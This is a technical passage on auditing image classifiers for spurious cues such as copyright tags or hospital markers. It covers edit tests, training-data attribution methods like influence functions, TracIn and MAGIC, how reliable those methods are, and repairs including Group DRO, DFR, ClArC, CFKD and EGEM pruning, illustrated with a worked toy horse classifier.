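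An edit can also remove too little. A retouched tag may leave a faint rectangle, and an autoencoder can only change what it can draw. Cohen and colleagues used one for Waterbirds that was trained on a very broad collection of photographs and had difficulty altering birds. If an autoencoder has never learned to draw copyright tags, it may blur the tag away when it first redraws the picture, before any edit. The relative change compares two redrawn pictures, so the tag would be missing from both and the engineer would find nothing. The engineer should therefore check that the classifier gives the redrawn picture the same label as the original.

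Generative edits tend to change several features at once. In the face experiments, counterfactuals for "smiling" also changed the outputs of the classifiers for an open mouth and high cheekbones, as one would expect from a real smile. If an edit to remove a pacemaker from an X-ray also makes the heart smaller, a flipped prediction doesn't show which change caused it.

The control edit catches only the side effects it shares with the main edit, so it helps to remove the cue in a second way too. Plumb and colleagues, for example, could either cover an object with a grey box or fill in its exact outline with a generative model. If 60% of the predicted labels flip with one method and 10% with the other, the edits themselves explain much of the result. Someone who doesn't know the classifier's output should also check a sample of edited pictures to confirm that the correct label hasn't changed.

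### From the decision to the training images

A successful edit test shows that the classifier uses the tag, but not where it learned to. Training-data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a decision. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced the best-known method to machine learning. It estimates how the loss on a test image $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training image $z$ counted slightly more:

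$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\hat\theta$ is the list of the trained network's weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows how the loss on an image changes when each weight rises slightly. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $n$ training images, removing $z$ changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$, so a negative influence means that the training image supported the test label. (Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks the supporting examples.)

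The invented horse classifier labelled a tagged cat "horse". To find out why, an engineer computes the loss for the label "horse" rather than the correct label, "cat". The gradients follow from the classifier's formula. The curvatures are assumed, and the tag's is low because few training pictures have a tag.

| | Shape weight | Tag weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the tagged cat | −0.06 | −0.29 |
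| Gradient for an untagged training horse | −0.57 | 0 |
| Gradient for a tagged training horse | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Curvature | 0.2 | 0.01 |

If we ignore any interaction between the two weights, the untagged horse has an influence of −(0.06 × 0.57)/0.2 = −0.17. The tagged horse has an influence of −(0.06 × 0.04)/0.2 − (0.29 × 0.03)/0.01 = −0.88, about five times as strong, although its gradient is much smaller. Few other pictures constrain the tag's weight, so one tagged horse can change it a lot. Koh and Liang give this as one reason why an image can have high influence. The other is a high training loss, which gives outliers and mislabelled pictures large gradients.

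The formula assumes that training reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian is also too large to compute for a big network, since a million weights give a trillion entries. Practical versions therefore approximate its effect.

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian. TracIn, the usual version, uses copies of the network saved during training and adds up

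$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)^\top\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights in copy $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size at that time. A high total means that training on $z$ also tended to lower the test loss. The choice of copies matters. At the start of training, with all weights at zero, the invented classifier's product is 0.33 for the tagged horse and 0.08 for the untagged one. In the finished classifier, the order is reversed, at 0.01 and 0.03, because the classifier is already confident about tagged horses and learns little more from them.

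Retraining is the most direct way to measure the effect of training images. Removing one image and retraining shows that image's effect, while training on many random subsets shows each image's average effect. Some methods of the second kind are modelled on the Shapley value, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes them as treating training like a cooperative game. For a suspected cue, it is simpler to remove all the tagged pictures, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random untagged horse pictures. If the edit test no longer flips predictions, the tagged pictures taught the classifier the cue.

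Attribution can also start from a concept instead of a decision. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) takes a vision transformer that identifies individual gorillas and traces its concepts back to its training images. An engineer could do the same for a direction that represents the tag.

### Reading the top-ranked images

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the training images that most influence a prediction can reveal whether it depends on meaningful similarity or on background and lighting. If a few images account for most of the influence and share the cue with the test image but not the object, the classifier probably relies on a few unusual examples. For a cat labelled "horse", the top five might be tagged horses photographed from five different angles. A handful of images can be enough to make a network learn a spurious rule.

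A concentrated ranking isn't sufficient evidence, because outliers with high loss can rank near the top for almost any test image. To help identify these outliers, the engineer can combine the ranking with the edit test by ranking the training images for the tagged cat image, then removing the tag and ranking them again for the same label. Training images that stay at the top are probably general outliers, and those that drop out are connected to the tag.

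When a cue is common, however, no single image has much influence. If a thousand horses have the tag, removing one leaves 999 others. The engineer should therefore compare the total influence of tagged and untagged horses. Without that comparison, the ranking may look like a list of horses, and such rankings didn't help people spot the flawed dog breed classifier.

Adding up individual scores can also miss a joint effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and otherwise 0. When all four groups are present, removing any one leaves the output at 1, so each appears to have no effect, but removing groups 1 and 2 together changes it to 0. The images of two photographers who use the same copyright tag could form such a pair. Tailor, Felicioni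 and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole subsets by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them. This favours varied subsets over subsets of near-duplicates.

### How reliable the rankings are

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimated influence of single training images with the effect of removing them and continuing to train. For a convolutional network with 2,600 weights on handwritten digits, the rank correlations were 0.87 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.82 for one with a median loss. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they were 0.36 and 0.09. For two ImageNet test images, they were below 0.15.

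Accuracy generally fell as networks became deeper or wider. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made a big difference in some networks. In a tiny network that classified flowers from four measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

The retraining results in these comparisons are also noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) also found more fragility in larger models and traced it partly to randomness in training. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) argues that the validation procedures may cause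 the fragility.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that an image's influence fades as training continues, even when nothing in the training is random. A low correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining is therefore partly a fault of the test and partly a real limit of the estimates, which better tests can't remove.

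Newer studies remove groups of images. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs after retraining on many random subsets. Noise lowers this score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found that for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the variance from random training differences was typically 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. With $R$ training runs per subset and a noise ratio $\lambda$, the expected correlation is

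$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

A perfect method would therefore score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from repeated runs and correct for it. Published scores without this correction may understate a method's accuracy.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the noise by fixing every random choice in training and predicting how that particular network would have changed with different data. The method gives each training image a weight of 1, then works backwards through every training step to calculate how the test loss depends on each image's weight. This calculates the influence function without the usual approximations. The method then predicts the effect of removing a group of images by adding up their individual effects.

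*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a version that needs less compute. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many test images, so SPELL chooses a few informative mixtures and estimates the result for each image from them. All the scores below are for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Backward passes for 500 test images | Score, 1% of training data removed | Score, 5% removed |
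|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, original test | 500 | 0.96 | |
| MAGIC, repeated by Chen and colleagues | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

In the original test, earlier methods scored about 0.25. They included TRAK, which compares compressed gradients from several networks, and EK-FAC, which uses a better approximation of the Hessian. These methods may have scored lower partly because they predict the average over many training runs, while the test used one fixed run.

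MAGIC is the best choice for explaining a few decisions of a small image classifier. On CIFAR-10, explaining one test image takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the training images' weights have predictable effects. Standard training often isn't smooth, so the developer may have to modify the procedure, and the explanation then describes the modified network.

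The scores also come from removing random images, but the tagged horses are not a random group. The scores predict the effect of removing images less accurately as more are removed. For a decision with serious consequences, the engineer should use the ranking to choose a group of images and then retrain without it.

### Without the training data

A hospital that buys a classifier usually gets neither the training images nor the program that trained it. The methods have different requirements:

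| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Edit test | The classifier's outputs and suitable test pictures |
| Counterfactual alignment | The classifier's gradients, an autoencoder and classifiers for the suspected cues |
| Influence functions | The trained weights and the training images |
| Gradient tracing | Copies of the weights from during training and the training images |
| MAGIC | The training images and an exactly repeatable, smooth training run |
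| Retraining without the cue | The training images and the training program |

The hospital can therefore establish that the classifier depends on a tag, and how often, even if the supplier only provides access over the internet. It can't establish which training images caused this. Searching a public collection for similar pictures may suggest a source, but doesn't show that the classifier was trained on them. The hospital can instead send the supplier its edited pictures and ask for a ranking of the training images or a retrained classifier.

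Even the supplier may have only part of the training data. If it started from a pretrained model, it can rank its own images but not the pretraining images. If the classifier inherited a sensitivity to text from that model, the edit test could confirm text as a real cue, but the ranking would show only the supplier's images that happened to reinforce the sensitivity.

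## Deciding whether to reject, restrict or repair the classifier

After an audit, the classifier's owner can withhold its label for a single image, restrict the classifier to conditions in which its accuracy has been measured, repair it, or stop using it.

| Audit result | The next decision | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed cue | Withhold the label if it changes when the cue is removed | Repair it, or restrict it to images that can't contain the cue |
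| An OOD image | Withhold the label | Keep it, but restrict it if such images keep arriving |
| No cue found, few audit images | Use the label if the image matches the audited conditions | Restrict it to those conditions, and consider pruning it |

A classifier doesn't always need repair when a test confirms that it relies on a spurious cue. In the invented edit test, adding a copyright tag to pictures of other animals caused 53 percentage points more false "horse" labels than the control edit. If 2% of incoming pictures of other animals have a tag, the classifier will mislabel about 1% of all such pictures because of it. A photo agency could accept that error rate, but it would be harder to accept in a hospital, where the errors would affect the patients of whichever ward uses the marker.

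If the mark is always in the same corner, the easiest fix is to crop that corner from every picture. The owner then has to remeasure accuracy, because the classifier has lost evidence it relied on for pictures such as the tagged horse seen from behind. Some classifiers, such as the COVID-19 detector whose positive and negative X-rays came from separate sources, should be rejected and retrained on new data.

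A single OOD image is a reason to withhold the classifier's label for that image, but not to change the classifier. If a new scanner produces such images every day, staff can label a sample to measure the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier labels 90% of 200 scans correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which may be small enough to approve the scanner or rule it out. If the images show a class the classifier doesn't have, the developer has to add it, because none of the repairs below adds a class.

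An audit that finds no problems supports only a limited approval, since the sample may have missed a rare tag. The owner should record which scanners, hospitals and patient groups the audit covered, and send images from any others to a person.

### Four repairs for a known cue

Most repairs begin by sorting the training pictures into four groups by label and cue: horses with a tag, horses without one, other animals with a tag, and other animals without one. The rare groups matter most because the cue predicts the wrong label in them.

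Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) gives each group in the training data a weight and raises the weight of groups with a high loss, so the network can't do well by ignoring a small group. A large network can still memorise a few rare pictures, so the method also needs a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights.

DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps the network and refits only its last layer, on a set with equally many pictures from each group. It assumes that the network already detects the horse and merely gives the tag too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of this set, so a developer with only eight pictures of tagged cats can use only eight from each group.

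The ClArC methods (class artifact compensation) look for the cue's direction in the network's activations. One way to find it is to take pictures of a single class and subtract the average activations without the cue from the average with it. P-ClArC then removes that direction from every picture's activations $a$:

$$a' = a - v v^\top (a - z)$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average without the cue. In the invented horse classifier, $v$ points along the tag input, so a tagged horse with inputs (1.5, 1) becomes (1.5, 0) and gets the same score as an untagged one. If the few tagged horses also have clearer outlines, $v$ tilts toward the shape input and the method removes some of the shape too. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to a change along $v$.

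Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates pictures that the training data lack. A generative model alters each training picture until the classifier changes its label, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, checks whether the true class has changed too. For example, if adding a tag to a picture of a cat changes the classifier's label to "horse", the teacher labels the altered picture "cat" and it is added to the training data. CFKD requires no group labels and can work even if the original data contain no tagged cats.

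### How well the repairs worked

Delzer and Bender compared these repairs on the datasets they had used to test SpRAy. They gave every method except CFKD the true group labels. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent. Each class has a rare group in the symmetric versions, but only one class does in the asymmetric versions.

| Dataset | Unrepaired | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
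|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
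| Breast cancer tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the best average accuracy in six of the nine cases, but a repaired classifier can have a good average and still do badly on one group. CFKD's accuracy on its worst group was below 68% in six of the nine cases, and on the asymmetric tissue images it fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. The generated tissue looked plausible to them, but a pathologist would be needed to judge it properly.

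The test conditions also put the older methods at a disadvantage. The recommended way to use DFR is to refit the last layer on pictures the network hasn't seen, but here DFR had to reuse training pictures. On most datasets the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, with 93 pictures per group and some of them still misclassified, DFR came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

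Instead of a human expert, the CFKD experiments used a second network, trained on a balanced version of the data, as the teacher. Few developers have such a network, and one who did could use it as the classifier. If a human judged four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures, the 4,000 judgements would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each.

Bender also co-developed CFKD and the image generator it uses. Bender, Delzer and colleagues presented the method at greater length in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). The paper's CFKD scores for the symmetric datasets and Follicles match those in the table to the decimal, so the later comparison isn't independent confirmation.

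Controls in the 2025 paper show that the gain comes from the teacher's knowledge. Adding random variations from the same kind of generative model raised the average on Squares only to 54.9%, and a teacher that answered at random reduced the network to guessing. In a test on Squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher also improved the network, but less than the balanced network did.

The choice of generator matters just as much. On the tissue images, CFKD reached 78.7% accuracy with the researchers' own generator, but with three others accuracy stayed at the unrepaired classifier's 55.3% or fell below it. The gains were smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. With only a new last layer on top of UNI, CFKD raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, while DFR reached 73.6% with much less work.

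### Choosing settings with two pictures

Every repair has settings, such as which layer to change and how strongly, and developers usually keep the version that does best on validation pictures. In all of Delzer and Bender's datasets except Follicles, each rare group had only two validation pictures, so a single picture changes its group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that classifies half of a rare group's pictures correctly has a one in four chance of getting both validation pictures right, so a search through dozens of settings will easily find one that scores well by luck.

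The ClArC methods suffered most, because they have the most settings to search. On the asymmetric hair pictures, P-ClArC worked best at layer 6 on the test images but at layer 1 on the validation images. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, and changing only the formula for the cue's direction would have given 81.1%.

Errors in the group labels made the choice even harder. With the labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC lowered the average on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%. On smiling faces it reached only 57.0%, because the mislabelled validation pictures led the researchers to pick the wrong version. Another of its 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the version chosen with correct labels.

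For a developer with eight tagged cats, this suggests spending the first week looking for more rather than comparing methods. If there are none, a method with few settings, such as Group DRO, is less likely to produce a version that scores best by chance. CFKD avoids the problem by choosing a version based on feedback accuracy, the share of altered validation pictures for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Measuring this requires no rare pictures, though the result depends on the generator and the teacher.

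### Pushing two heatmaps apart

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use heatmaps in the repair itself. They train two networks side by side, one to predict the label and one to predict the cue, and penalise overlap between their Grad-CAM maps:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{cue}} + \lambda_s\, S(M_{\text{label}}, M_{\text{cue}})$$

$S$ measures how similar the two maps are. If the cue network uses the corner, training penalizes the label network for using it too. The method requires a cue label for every training picture and roughly doubles the training time.

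eX2L compared best with the other methods on the hard version of Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures in which the breeds appear against new backgrounds at test time. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.3% with eX2L, 54.4% with Group DRO and 54.9% with ordinary training. These are averages of three runs, and eX2L's runs had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. eX2L's accuracy was only 38.0% with a different similarity measure, and its lead over Group DRO shrank to 2.8 points with a larger network. Group DRO did better on an easier version of Spawrious, 90.3% to 88.1%, and the two methods tied on hair colour in CelebA, where the label and the cue occupy much of the same area.

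Even when the maps are separate, activations over the dog can carry information about the background, because each position in a late layer draws on a wide area of the picture. The evidence for eX2L is therefore its accuracy figures rather than its tidy heatmaps, which the network was trained to produce.

### Pruning what the audit never saw

The repairs described so far need a known cue or a teacher who can recognise one in altered pictures. Linhardt and colleagues address the case where the user accepts every explanation because none of the audit pictures contains the spurious tag. Their method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), keeps the features that the explanations show the classifier using on those pictures and weakens the rest. It needs the network's weights but not its original training data.

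For one weight $w$ applied to an activation $a$, EGEM looks for a new value that keeps the explanation $aw$ close to the old one while making the weight small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aw - aw_{\text{old}})^2\big] + \lambda w^2$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the clean audit pictures. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = c\,w_{\text{old}}$, with

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}.$$

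In practice, the software leaves the weights alone and multiplies each activation by its $c$.

Suppose the audit pictures for the horse classifier are all untagged horses with a shape value of 1.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. For shape, $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is 2.25, so $c$ is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. For the tag it is 0, so $c$ is 0. The classifier becomes

$$\text{horse logit} = 1.8 \times \text{shape} + 0 \times \text{tag} - 2.5.$$

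The untagged horse now scores 0.2 instead of 0.5 and keeps its label. The tagged cat has a shape value of 0.2. Its score drops from 0.9 to −2.14 and it loses its false label, without anyone having to know that the tag existed.

The margin is small, though. If half of the audit pictures are untagged cats, $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ for shape falls to 1.145, $c$ falls to 0.82, and the horse scores −0.04. A developer would then have to choose a smaller $\lambda$.

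Neurons in a real network rarely respond to only one feature. Suppose one neuron computes shape plus tag and another computes shape minus tag. Both are active on clean pictures, so EGEM keeps both, and the tag still affects the output. PCA-EGEM first finds the directions in which the activations vary on clean pictures, then applies the same rule to those directions. The two neurons always rise and fall together on clean pictures, but a tag raises one and lowers the other. The activations don't vary in that direction on clean pictures, so $c$ is 0 there and the tag's effect is removed. If the tag had changed only one of the neurons, part of its effect would remain.

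Linhardt and colleagues refined several networks with up to 700 clean pictures per class, then added the cue to every test picture:

- On handwritten digits with a small corner mark, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy. After pruning with either version, the mark made almost no difference.
- On skin lesions with a coloured patch, PCA-EGEM was the only method to gain more than ten points on patched pictures. Retraining on the clean pictures left the network about as sensitive to the patch as before.
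- On ImageNet's cartons with a watermark, PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in most comparisons. On mountain bikes with a grey frame, no method helped.

The PCA version of EGEM is a better default than plain EGEM because it kept its accuracy when the cue was blur or a colour shift on the digits, while plain EGEM lost accuracy.

The clearest figures come from a test on text, in which a network that classified film reviews had learned to rely on a stock sentence at the end of positive ones. Adding that sentence to every review cut the network's accuracy from 92.4% to 50%. After pruning, accuracy was 90.1% without the sentence and 88.8% with it.

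### What pruning costs

The factor $c$ doesn't separate spurious cues from valid but rare features. Suppose a neuron detects a sign of an uncommon disease, and activates with strength 1 on 1% of the audit scans and 0 on the rest. Then $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is 0.01, and with $\lambda$ at 0.25 the neuron keeps only 4% of its influence.

The recommended way to choose the pruning strength wouldn't prevent this. A user without any tagged pictures can't measure the benefit of pruning, so Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation pictures by at most 1% to 5%. Missing every case of a disease that affects 1% of patients lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. A hospital should therefore set a separate limit for each diagnosis and include rare but important cases in the audit set.

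A milder form of this drawback appeared in a network that recognises blond hair. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. After pruning, it recognised more of the blond people who were men or wore neckties, but fewer of those who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. Pruning had weakened the indirect cues that the network must rely on when hair is hard to see.

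The owner can also keep both the original and the pruned classifier and compare their outputs in use, as Linhardt and colleagues suggest for catching remaining biases. The tagged cat scores 0.9 on the original horse classifier and −2.14 on the pruned one, so the software could send the image to a person. The tagged horse seen from behind scores 2.5 and −0.7, so it would go to a person too. For a hospital that can't tell whether pruning has removed a spurious cue or a symptom, this is safer than replacing the original classifier with the pruned one.

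### Checking a repair

The check should start by repeating the intervention test that confirmed the cue, with the same control edit, on pictures not used in the repair. The number of pictures matters because if none of 100 labels flips, the true flip rate is probably below 3%, but if neither of two flips, it could still be as high as 78%.

The owner also needs to know the classifier's accuracy for each group on data from another source, preferably one where the cue is absent or its link to the label is reversed. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), the repairs gained only 1 to 3 percentage points on test images with the original correlation, but between 3% and about 10% on digits where the link between writing style and label was the reverse of that in training. A developer who tests only on data that resemble the training set could therefore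 discard a working repair or keep an ineffective one.

New data can also reveal that a repaired classifier has replaced one spurious cue with another. Retraining on a small clean set may teach the network a different coincidental pattern in that set. Pruning avoids this risk because it can only weaken existing responses. If a repaired pneumonia detector has stopped using the hospital's marker but now uses the contrast of the hospital's scanner, it will pass the marker test and still be inaccurate at the next hospital.

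A better-looking heatmap is weak evidence that a repair worked. The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues showed that maps can highlight a mark whether or not the network relies on it, and methods such as eX2L train the map directly. The owner should therefore run more edit tests whether the map still highlights the corner or now highlights the horse.

Repairing a classifier also changes its activations and scores, so the developer has to set a new OOD threshold before anyone uses the classifier. If the repaired classifier still fails the edit test, the owner can crop the corner, restrict the classifier to sources without the tag, or stop using it.
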